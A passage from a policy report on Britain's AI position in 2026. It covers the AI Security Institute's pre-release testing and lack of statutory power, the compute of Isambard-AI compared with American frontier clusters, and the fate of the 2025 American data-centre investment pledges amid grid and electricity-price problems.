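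Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google announced on 30 September that it would release Argon only to a limited group for the time being. It is unclear when AISI first got the model. Politico named OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google, as the companies Washington had approached. If Google received the same request and gave Argon to AISI anyway, DeepMind's presence in London may have made a difference. If Google waited until Washington reversed its position, the London laboratory brought Britain no special treatment. Narayan's confirmation came only after the reversal, so it is consistent with either account.

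### Ministers' plans for legislation

Labour's promise to regulate the most powerful models has become vaguer. In March 2025 Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, told MPs that the government was "clear in its ambition" to bring forward legislation (Hansard). When an MP asked in July whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, at the point of use. Ministers gave the Lords a similar answer in October (Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). Regulating use makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, but it does little about a developer whose unreleased model can break into well-defended networks.

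The government's tone changed in 2026. According to IT Pro's *Reports*, Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider compulsory testing before deployment if that became the best way to protect the public, and called Britain's existing early access "really, really unique" because only the United States had the same. In September the government declined to support a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but did not rule out narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo (2026)). Later that month, Narayan (2026) told Byrne in a letter that the government was still considering the full range of interventions.

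On 12 October, in a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan promised that "we will legislate wherever necessary" but did not announce a frontier AI bill. Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate of four people because earlier laws protecting child workers had no one to enforce them, and concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. The 1833 act also gave its inspectors the right to enter any working mill. AISI has many more than four experts but no equivalent right, so it must ask companies for access.

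The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest thing to frontier AI legislation now before Parliament. It tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and IT contractors, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers are considering additions that would cover near misses involving AI and the risk of losing control of it. Most of these duties would fall on potential victims of AI-assisted attacks. The bill would not give AISI the right to test a model or ministers the power to delay its release.

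On 30 November, Prime Minister Burnham made a more ambitious proposal, asking for international agreement on four principles: that people can control AI systems and intervene when they go wrong, that developers disclose risks and incidents, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves the public good. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the laboratories. The government hopes to turn the principles into a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027, and AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

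Britain could legislate sooner. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator for the development of the most advanced AI, and the business committee wants statutory access and a power to stop. But the committee acknowledges that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction.

### Whether testing amounts to power

The best evidence that AISI shapes frontier models comes from the companies. In 2025 OpenAI said AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, covering GPT-5 and an agent built into ChatGPT, and that the company had made engineering fixes in response. Anthropic said one AISI discovery had led it to restructure part of its safeguards. Very few governments can claim to have changed products used worldwide in this way. A minister told MPs in April 2026 that AISI's findings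 lead to tangible changes before deployment, but did not name a case (Hansard).

These effects are real, but the companies wanted them. A developer is usually glad to have a skilled outsider find holes in its safeguards, particularly when the taxpayer funds the work. Similarly, a penetration tester hired to break into a bank's computers and report the weaknesses improves the bank's security but has no say over whether the bank can operate. To show that AISI has power over companies as well as being useful to them, its supporters would need a case in which a company acted against its own interests in a way it otherwise would not have.

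The release of Mythos 5.1 is the closest thing so far to a test of whether AISI's approval is essential to a release, and it suggests that it isn't. Anthropic lost AISI's early testing but released the model to American customers anyway, without the delay that would be expected if approval were essential. One case proves little, especially since American testers did see the model. But they may be an adequate substitute for AISI, which would also make its approval less necessary.

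AISI has more obvious influence over the British government. On 29 November it wrote to Burnham that, though it remained highly uncertain, AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs and called for international rules. He had already questioned Amodei and Hassabis about the risks that weekend. Few heads of government have their own advisers who have tested Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's models before release.

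Knowing early what a new model can do is useful in Britain even if it never alters the model's release. Burnham told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. In two pilot programmes, government experts used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. Officials who know what the next model can do have a better idea of which repairs are urgent. But they need to know in time, and in September the US government wanted to repair its own systems first.

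The government and the companies already have a few facts that would largely settle how much power AISI has. The most valuable would be a dated record of a release that changed after an AISI finding. It would include what the company had planned, what AISI told it, what the company then did, and whether CAISI or the company's own staff had already found the same problem. A delay of several weeks that the company had resisted would be strong evidence of AISI's power, whereas a quick repair to a filter would be evidence of good testing. AISI could publish such a record some months after each release, without the technical details, if the developers agreed.

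Mythos 5.1 could supply more evidence. If AISI eventually tests it and finds serious problems that the Americans missed, both Anthropic and the US government will have a selfish reason not to leave AISI out again. It also matters why American officials relented in October. If they needed British test results, they would probably hesitate to make the same request again. If they were doing Burnham a favour, they could repeat it when the next model is ready.

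Judging by what is public so far, AISI affects how well developers protect their models but not whether or when they release them, so it gives Britain little of what the control test requires. If Parliament required a licence to sell frontier models in Britain, early testing by AISI could be a condition of it. But if the US government forbade a company to share its model, the company would obey, and British ministers would have to waive the testing requirement or keep the model out of the country.

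## Isambard-AI and public computing power measured against frontier training

If a foreign government or company can withhold its models from Britain, an obvious response is for the British state to train its own. Its most powerful computer for this is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. Isambard-AI has greatly expanded what British academics can do with AI, but the machines that train current frontier models are about two hundred times larger.

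### The machine in Bristol

Isambard-AI contains 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each combines an ordinary processor with an H100, the chip many developers used to train their leading models in 2024. The machine sits in container-like units in a car park on the edge of Bristol and draws just under 5 megawatts.

The electricity supply determined Isambard-AI's size. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024) describe in *Isambard-AI* how their university first proposed 3,000 chips in July 2023. Within weeks, officials asked for the largest machine the site could power, and the suppliers fitted 5,448 chips into the 5 megawatts the university had to spare. The government announced the project that September, shortly before the Bletchley summit, and the full system was running by mid-2025, which is very quick for a public supercomputer. But a government that wanted to train frontier models would have worked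 out how many chips it needed and then looked for the power.

Isambard-AI cost £225 million to build and will cost about £75 million to run over five years, according to TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know*. The state pays for all of it. The largest earlier British research systems of this kind had a few hundred older chips each. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues estimate that Isambard-AI increased the country's AI computing performance about thirtyfold.

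In November 2025 Isambard-AI ranked eleventh on the TOP500, the best-known list of supercomputers. That rank overstates its standing among AI machines, because the TOP500 measures high-precision scientific arithmetic and few of the companies that own the largest AI clusters enter them.

Isambard-AI belongs to the AI Research Resource, a group of public machines that British researchers, smaller companies and public bodies can use free of charge. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) divides the time between general users, scientific programmes that match national priorities, and two bodies with guaranteed access, AISI and the Sovereign AI unit, which passes some of its share to companies it supports. A single training run that used the whole machine would displace all of these users.

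### What 21 exaFLOPS means

The government and the university give Isambard-AI's speed as 21 exaFLOPS, or 21 billion billion operations a second. That figure applies to one kind of arithmetic under favourable conditions, and the machine runs much more slowly when training a large model.

Computers store numbers in formats of different lengths. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, and a 16-bit number about 65,000. Shorter numbers take less work to multiply, so a chip can process more of them each second, but rounding loses more detail. In training, an adjustment to the weights is lost if it is too small for the format. Developers therefore do much of the work in 16-bit arithmetic, though they have learned to do some of it in 8-bit. Climate scientists often need 64 bits, and at that precision Isambard-AI manages about 0.2 exaFLOPS, a hundredth of the headline speed.

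The headline figure also relies on a feature called sparsity. If half the numbers in a calculation are zeros arranged in a suitable pattern, the chip can skip them and finish in half the time. Weights in training do not normally have this pattern. NVIDIA's GH200 data sheet (2023) lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity and 1,979 trillion without it. Only the figure with sparsity, multiplied by 5,448 chips, gives 21 exaFLOPS. In 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, each chip reaches 990 trillion operations a second, which makes 5.4 exaFLOPS for the whole machine.

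Even that figure is a theoretical maximum. In a large training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and engineers have to repeat some work after breakdowns. Reaching 40 per cent of the maximum is a reasonable result. At that rate, Isambard-AI's practical speed for training a large model is a little over 2 exaFLOPS, about a tenth of the advertised figure.

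### How long a frontier run would take

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's Senate Bill 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The time Isambard-AI would need to get there follows from the numbers above:

- 5,400 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 = 2.16 × 10¹⁸ operations per second
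- 10²⁶ ÷ (2.16 × 10¹⁸) = about 46 million seconds, or roughly 540 days

The run would take about 710 days at 30 per cent efficiency and about 430 days at 50 per cent. Doing all the arithmetic in 8-bit could at best halve the time. In every case the run would occupy the whole machine for most of a year or longer, and the model would be well behind the frontier by the time it was finished.

Passing 10²⁶ operations would no longer put a model at the frontier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described that threshold as larger than any training run up to then and expected governments to raise it as models grew. The largest training run of known size is now the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to repeat.

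The training compute of late-2026 models is harder to estimate, because developers rarely publish it. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs have grown at that rate since Grok 4, they now require about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take Isambard-AI about seventy years.

That estimate is probably high. Each earlier GPT model had been about a hundred times larger than the last, and on that trend GPT-5, released in 2025, would have needed 10²⁷ operations just for pretraining, the first stage of training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less, after the very large GPT-4.5 had disappointed. Some of today's best models may therefore have used little more compute than Grok 4. The plausible range for Isambard-AI is several years to several decades.

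Isambard-AI could train an older kind of model from scratch. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Isambard-AI could perform that many in about three and a half months, and with the methods developers have found since then, the resulting model should be considerably better than GPT-4. If the British state used Isambard-AI, its best machine, for nothing else, it would have roughly the same raw computing power in 2026 as the leading American company had in 2022.

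### The machines that train frontier models

Woodward and Rogoyski measure frontier computing in clusters of 100,000 AI chips. Each cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts, depending on the chips and the cooling. xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, was the world's largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, with 200,000 chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts its hardware cost at $7 billion and its power draw at 300 megawatts. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have cost $3.5 billion and drawn 150 megawatts, within both of Woodward and Rogoyski's ranges.

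Epoch AI compares sites that use different chips by converting their capacity into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips that would have the same computing performance. By its estimates, the record for a single site was 100,000 in September 2024 and has doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts xAI's second Memphis site at 1.1 million. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, draws slightly more electricity but has less computing power.

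| Site | H100-equivalents | Power | Capital cost | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time to repeat Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 5 MW | £225 million | 540 days | Over 7 years |
| Cluster of 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 130–180 MW | $3–5 billion | 29 days | 5 months |
| New Carlisle | About 700,000 | 1,037 MW | $35 billion | 4 days | 3 weeks |
| Colossus 2 | About 1.1 million | 946 MW | $36 billion | Under 3 days | 2 weeks |

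The times assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent efficiency, with the entire site working on one model. The last assumption favours the American sites, because several companies share Colossus 2 and owners use much of their equipment to serve customers. Power estimates in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) have about an 80 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. But the American sites are more than a hundred times Isambard-AI's size, so such an error would not change the comparison.

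A developer also needs computing power for more than the final training run. It first runs many smaller experiments to find out which methods work, and afterwards it runs the model for its users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents across all its sites, based on the company's own disclosure of its electrical capacity. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much in about four days as it costs to build Isambard-AI and run it for five years.

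The government's 2025 roadmap acknowledges that British data centres, public and private, are too small for frontier training.

### What the government plans to build

| System | Money | Date | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenith, Cambridge | £36 million | Opened June 2026 | AI for science, health and energy |
| Expansion of the AI Research Resource | Over £1 billion | Twentyfold by 2030 | Public AI research of all kinds |
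| New AI supercomputer, part of that expansion | £750 million | Early 2028, then 2029–30 | Mixed, with an emphasis on inference |
| Next National Supercomputing Service, Edinburgh | Up to £750 million | 2027 in the original plan | High-precision modelling and simulation |

Zenith is an upgrade to Dawn, Cambridge's earlier AI machine. Hazell reports that Dell built it with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, and that it delivers about six times Dawn's performance. Zenith widens access and gives the state a second supplier, but does not change the comparison with Memphis.

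The plan's central promise is a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 to 420 in 2030. If ministers keep counting as they did for Isambard-AI, 420 exaFLOPS corresponds to about 106,000 H100s. The whole programme in 2030 would then be about as powerful as the world's largest single site was in September 2024. Its machines would also be spread across several places, with some of the capacity rented from cloud companies, which would make them harder to use for a single training run.

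DSIT defines an AI exaFLOP as a billion billion calculations a second but doesn't specify a number format. Nvidia's newer chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise. The government could therefore reach 420 AI exaFLOPs on paper with considerably less than twenty times Isambard-AI's training capacity. Publishing the 16-bit speed without sparsity beside the headline figure would remove the ambiguity.

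Most of the new capacity should come from the £750 million supercomputer that Starmer's government announced in June 2026 as the largest item in its £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), which invites research organisations to host the machine, sets out a first phase in early 2028 using up to 10 megawatts and a full service in the financial year 2029–30 using 20 to 30 megawatts. In late July the government was still looking for a site.

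At Colossus 2's ratio of computing power to electricity, 20 to 30 megawatts would support about 24,000 to 35,000 H100-equivalents, or four to six times Isambard-AI's computing power. Chips in 2029 will do more per megawatt, perhaps several times more, so the machine could be much more powerful. It would still have less than a thirtieth of the electricity that New Carlisle can already draw.

The £750 million machine is also not mainly for training, as £400 million will go on specialised chips, chiefly for inference. The first £150 million of that £400 million is an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets an agreed specification. The remaining £350 million of the budget has to cover conventional chips, the data centre and associated infrastructure. The emphasis is on inference partly because British start-ups such as Fractile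 and Olix design inference chips, and ministers want to be their first large customer.

The rest of the plan supports the chip industry directly. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* lists £120 million to help companies design and test new chips, £45 million for skills, and up to £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank for an investment fund run by the Californian firm Playground Global. If British designs sell well abroad, other countries will have a reason to care about British supplies. That would help the UK gain leverage more than it would help it train a frontier model.

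The Edinburgh machine is easy to confuse with the new AI supercomputer because both cost £750 million. Blackman treats them as one in *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*. The Edinburgh machine will replace ARCHER2, the national supercomputer for work such as climate modelling and materials science, where rounding errors build up enough to make 64-bit arithmetic worthwhile. Under the roadmap, it was due in 2027 and would also handle some AI work. As of June 2026, the government had not yet opened the tender, so 2027 now looks optimistic.

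### Shares of the world's compute

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Estimates for China vary with what they count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's share at about an eighth of the world total, including smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts it at just over 5 per cent, counting only chips that Chinese companies own and excluding smuggled ones.

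Britain and everyone else share the remaining 18 per cent. Electricity capacity gives a rough estimate of Britain's part. DSIT wanted 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, which it described as three times the capacity of all British data centres in 2025. That implies about 2 gigawatts in 2025, most of it unsuited to AI. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, which would draw about 30 gigawatts at the original Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip. If between a tenth and a quarter of British capacity held AI chips, the country had roughly 1 per cent of the world's AI compute, give or take half a percentage point. Private companies, many of them American, own nearly all of Britain's AI compute.

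The state's own share is far smaller. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips made up about 0.03 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. Britain is not unusual in this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers 500 machines built since 2019, found that companies' share of computing performance had risen quickly while the share held by governments and universities had fallen.

The planned expansion would not reverse that. A twentyfold increase over five years is about 1.8-fold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the world's total AI computing power grows at that rate, it will increase about a hundredfold over the same five years, and the government's share will fall by four-fifths even if it meets its target.

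### Whether falling costs will close the gap

AI is getting cheaper quickly, which is one argument for Britain to wait. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Training gets cheaper too, because chips improve and researchers find methods that get the same ability from less compute.

If better methods alone cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, then two years after Grok 4, an equally good model would take about 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Isambard-AI could train it in about 300 days instead of seven years. But the leading developers also use the better methods, on larger machines. If their training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest would by then take 1.25 × 10²⁸ operations, or more than 180 years on Isambard-AI.

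Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of frontier training grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, a budget that pays for a complete frontier run now would pay for between a quarter and a twelfth of one two years later. Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be possible by 2030, using 5 gigawatts of power and costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

Belfield also acknowledged that such projections would be undermined if, for example, one place could not supply enough electricity or larger runs did not produce better models. If the leaders reached such limits or ran out of money, the cost of matching them would start to fall, and a patient country could catch up. GPT-5 showed that growth can pause in one part of training, but companies are still building for much larger runs. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,260 megawatts in 2028, more than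 twice the size of anything now operating. A British government that relied on a slowdown would be assuming that the plans of every large American developer will fail.

A more practical objection to rebuilding last year's model is that Britain can download an open-weight model only a few months behind the leaders. A British model of the same quality would be worth the expense only if the government distrusted the available weights, needed to know exactly what data had gone into the model, or expected developers to stop releasing open weights. These concerns are serious for defence and intelligence work, but much less so for a council that wants help drafting letters.

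### What the public machines are good for

Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so Isambard-AI is more useful as a reserve than as a frontier training machine. Each copy of Kimi K3 needs about 30 chips, so the whole machine could hold about 180 copies. Those could keep a cyber defence team and some essential services working through an American cut-off, though they could not serve the whole country. The government could lawfully redirect the machine, because the rules for the AI Research Resource provide for rapid use in emergencies, including security crises.

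Isambard-AI also has more than enough computing power to adapt an existing model. Cosine's coding model, Lumen Sovereign, has a budget of 500,000 chip-hours, according to Blackman. The entire machine could supply that in less than four days. The budget is so small because Cosine is not training the model from scratch.

Many medium-sized runs are often more useful for safety research than one enormous run, because researchers need to change one thing at a time and see what happens. Hazell mentions that AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on Isambard-AI to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. AISI can use this state-funded machine to study how models in general go wrong, and it doesn't need a developer's permission to do so.

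Most of the other work is unrelated to frontier AI. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* describes projects to model proteins involved in heart disease, test whether skin-cancer apps work less well on some skin tones, and train language models that include Welsh, Gaelic and Cornish. Commercial developers have little reason to pay for a Cornish model. Free access also gives researchers experience using thousands of chips at once, which they could otherwise get only by joining a large company.

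The new supercomputer is a better reserve than Isambard-AI because it emphasises inference. With current chips, 20 to 30 megawatts could run several hundred copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. To use them in a crisis, the government would need to prepare the weights and software beforehand and decide in advance which hospitals, agencies and researchers would get priority.

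## The 2025 American investment pledges and what has been built

In September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit, a group of mostly American companies pledged to build large amounts of privately owned computing power in Britain. Starmer's government took the pledges as evidence that Britain was becoming an AI maker. Fifteen months later, the two best-known projects have lost their American customers. Other spending is going ahead, but the companies will decide how to use most of the new machines.

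### What the £31 billion consisted of

The UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* put companies' combined commitments at £31 billion. Microsoft promised £22 billion ($30 billion) and Google £5 billion. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, promised £1.5 billion, and the software company Salesforce £1.4 billion. AI Pathfinder, a British company, promised at least £1 billion, the investment firm BlackRock £500 million, and Scale AI, which prepares training data, £39 million. These pledges add up to £31.4 billion, so the total seems to include nothing for Nvidia or OpenAI, though both featured prominently in the announcement.

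RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?* credits Nvidia with a further £11 billion, for "AI factories" (data centres) and quantum technologies. With the Microsoft and Google pledges, that makes £38 billion, more than the whole official package. The figures probably overlap, because Nvidia mainly supplies chips that other companies buy or rent. The same chip could count towards Nvidia's £11 billion, the budget of the company that installs it and, as rent, Microsoft's £22 billion.

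The £31 billion also includes running costs, some of which the companies would have paid anyway. Only half of Microsoft's $30 billion is capital spending, according to Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, and the company has until 2028 to spend it. Google's £5 billion covers two years of research and engineering as well as construction, and includes Google DeepMind. Two more years of Google DeepMind's expenses at their 2024 level could account for £2.2 billion of that pledge without any new construction.

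Nvidia's pledge was clearer in chips than in pounds. It said it would work with partners to install 120,000 of its advanced chips in Britain. About half would go to Nscale, a young British company that builds AI data centres and rents out the machines. RCR Wireless' *Nscale outlines major UK AI infra commitment with partners* gives Nscale's exact British total as up to 58,640 chips, which is the sum of three projects:

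- 23,040 chips for Microsoft at Loughton, in Essex
- up to 31,000 for OpenAI's Stargate UK
- 4,600 for Nvidia's own cloud service, a figure from Fierce Network's *Nscale, Nvidia and OpenAI launch Stargate UK project*

These projects were therefore part of Nvidia's 120,000. Microsoft had agreed to rent the Loughton machines, but OpenAI had promised only to consider renting chips. Its *Introducing Stargate UK* said the company would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, with the potential for 31,000 later.

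### What the Tech Prosperity Deal obliges anyone to do

The two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, during the same visit. The text, which the White House published as *Memorandum of Understanding*, calls the governments "Participants", a word officials often choose over "parties" when they do not intend to create legal obligations.

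The law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* notes that the memorandum does not commit either government to change its laws or trade rules, or to provide specific funding. The companies' pledges are not part of the memorandum, so a company that cancelled a planned data centre would not breach it. The two governments agreed to set up a ministerial working group within six months and to review progress every year, according to Verdict.

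The United States suspended the deal in December 2025, less than three months after signing it, in a trade dispute over Britain's rules on American farm products, its online safety law and its Digital Services Tax. The tax takes 2 per cent of the revenue that the largest search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, so it falls mainly on American companies.

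Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that talks had restarted by February 2026, but that in late October the two sides had still not settled Britain's digital services tax or online safety. Washington had meanwhile threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries with digital taxes. Ventura (2026) reports in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* that Burnham's government signalled in August that it might reconsider the tax, after an American warning that the threat was "not a bluff". Kirkwood cites a Politico report that Britain would keep the tax until an international system could replace it.

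The suspension did not release any company from an obligation, and neither OpenAI nor Nscale has blamed it for what happened to their projects.

### OpenAI pauses Stargate UK

Stargate is OpenAI's programme of very large data centres, which began in the United States. The British version was to use several sites, starting with Cobalt Park near Newcastle. It appealed to the government mainly because OpenAI's models would run inside the country. Converge Digest lists national security, regulated finance and public services as uses where this might matter.

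OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, after the first chips were due. It blamed energy costs and regulation and said it would go ahead when conditions allowed long-term investment, according to Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment*. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK, pointed to the government's years of indecision about whether developers may train models on copyrighted work, but wondered whether copyright was the real reason or a convenient excuse. A dispute over training data would matter less to a data centre that mainly ran finished models.

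OpenAI was also cutting back elsewhere. It had planned to rent about half of a 230-megawatt site that Nscale was developing at Narvik, in northern Norway, but failed to close the deal, and Microsoft took the capacity instead (Quartz, 2026). Northern Norway has some of the cheapest electricity in Europe, so high electricity prices can explain only part of OpenAI's decision in Britain. The company was preparing to go public and had reason to avoid long, expensive contracts.

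### Loughton loses its customer and its power

Loughton was the more solid of the two projects. Nscale would spend £2 billion on a data centre in Essex that would use 50 megawatts at first and up to 90 later. It expected the 23,040 chips in the first quarter of 2027. They would run Azure, the cloud service through which Microsoft rents computing power to customers.

Development of the site was slow. In March 2026 The Guardian found a scaffolding yard there. Nscale had planning permission and an agreement for a 90-megawatt grid connection, but later learned that the power would not arrive in time for the planned opening, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on*. The company began considering generating electricity on site and reportedly talked to a Californian fuel-cell maker. By September, enough grid power was not expected until the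 2030s.

Microsoft pulled out of Nscale's Essex project in October. It has not given a reason, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026), but the lack of power is by far the most likely one. Wheatley's *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (2026) reports that the two companies' projects in Texas, Portugal and Norway were still believed to be on track. Nscale's share prospectus lists agreements with Microsoft worth $44 billion in total, running until 2033. A British company is therefore building large AI data centres for an American customer, mostly in other countries.

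Nscale still says it will build at Loughton, though it has no publicly announced customer for the site. It lost $1 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $141 million, so it would struggle to fill the building with chips before finding someone to rent them.

### What the companies have delivered

Google's data centre at Waltham Cross is open, but Google announced it in January 2024, and much of the construction took place before the 2025 pledge. That pledge, of £5 billion over two years, runs until about September 2027. Google's plan to buy another building in King's Cross suggests that it is still investing in Britain, although an office adds no computing power.

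Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton affects only part of its pledge. Microsoft already ran several groups of data centres in Britain and employed about 6,000 people there when it promised the £22 billion. Much of the money was for expanding and operating that business. Microsoft does not publish its capital spending by country, so outsiders cannot easily check how much of the $15 billion it has spent.

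Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, published for London Tech Week in June 2026, is the fullest progress report on the chips, but it does not give the number installed out of the promised 120,000. Most of its examples are still plans. CoreWeave was building in the government's AI Growth Zones, and seven other cloud companies were preparing British projects. BT and Nscale planned to put AI data centres at three existing BT sites. Nvidia also describes a £2 billion investment in British start-ups, made with venture capital firms. The money may help British companies grow, but it also gives Nvidia a stake in some of its future customers.

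The main new pledge in Nvidia's account comes from Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam. It plans three deployments that should reach a combined 65 megawatts in 2027, more than Loughton would have used at first. In 2026 AMD also pledged to invest in Britain, though the government paid for the AMD chips already running in Zenith.

| Project or pledge | What the company planned | Position in December 2026 |
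|---|---|---|
| Microsoft at Loughton | 23,040 chips from early 2027 | Microsoft has left and grid power is due in the 2030s |
| Microsoft's whole pledge | £22 billion by 2028, half of it capital spending | Under way, without Loughton |
| Stargate UK | Up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, perhaps 31,000 later | Paused since April |
| Google | £5 billion over two years | Waltham Cross is open and the pledge has nearly a year to run |
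| Nvidia and partners | 120,000 chips | 54,040 of them have lost their announced customer |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | Was building in AI Growth Zones in June |
| Nebius | 65 megawatts at three deployments | Due in 2027 |

Without the chips meant for Microsoft and OpenAI, Nscale's planned total in Britain falls from 58,640 to 4,600, all for Nvidia's cloud service. Some of the others may still arrive, because Nscale could find another tenant for Loughton and OpenAI has not formally cancelled Stargate UK.

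### Electricity prices

Industrial users have recently paid around £250 a megawatt-hour for electricity in Britain, including taxes, and about £65 in the United States, according to the British government's international price comparisons. British prices are high partly because gas-fired power stations often set the wholesale price, and partly because bills include charges for the network and for government energy policies. A large data centre can usually negotiate a better price than the average factory, but not one close to American levels.

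A data centre drawing 50 megawatts all year uses 438,000 megawatt-hours, which costs about £110 million at the average British price and about £28 million at the American price. If Nscale spread the cost of its £2 billion project over five years, the difference of roughly £80 million a year would add about a fifth to the annual cost. A developer that can choose any country would need a good reason to pay that, such as a British customer whose data has to stay in Britain.

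AI models can answer questions from hundreds of miles away with little noticeable delay, and training can happen anywhere with enough chips and power. High prices in Britain therefore push training abroad first, then any other work that doesn't have to be done there. Banks, hospitals and the security services may still pay more for local machines, but they mostly need them for running models rather than training them.

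### The grid queue

The main obstacle at Loughton was getting electricity to the site, not price. The national transmission network carries electricity over long distances, and a local distribution network, run around Loughton by UK Power Networks, delivers it to data centres. UK Power Networks would not discuss individual customers, but told The Register that many data centres could connect to its own network and were waiting for work on the national one (quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026)). Nscale calls the problem "London-wide". A company can therefore have a signed connection agreement and still wait years for electricity.

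The queue for grid connections has also grown. Ingham reports that the capacity in accepted or offered agreements rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, with data centres accounting for at least 80 gigawatts. Britain's total electricity demand peaks at about 45 gigawatts. Companies will never build most of these projects. Developers apply for several sites at once, or reserve power in the hope of selling the land to a data-centre company later. These applications delay other developers who are ready to build.

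In July 2026, Ofgem, the energy regulator, proposed that developers pay a deposit of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer. They would get the money back when the site was switched on, but lose it if they left the queue early. For a 90-megawatt site, the deposit would be between £21 million and £64 million. That should deter speculators, who currently risk little by waiting. It would help Nscale only if other projects had reserved existing capacity. If the transmission network is too small, it will still need new lines and substations.

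Some developers no longer want to wait. More than 100 British projects are considering gas generation, according to The Next Web. Gas turbines or fuel cells could get a data centre running years sooner, but they would increase emissions and expose the operator to gas prices, which are one reason British electricity is expensive.

### AI Growth Zones as the remedy

The government is using its AI Growth Zones to direct data centres to places where power is easier to obtain. The zone in north-east England includes Cobalt Park and a large site in Northumberland where the investment firm Blackstone expects its funds to spend £10 billion. Navigator Global reports that the zone should have 1.1 gigawatts by 2031. That is slightly more than Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana already draws.

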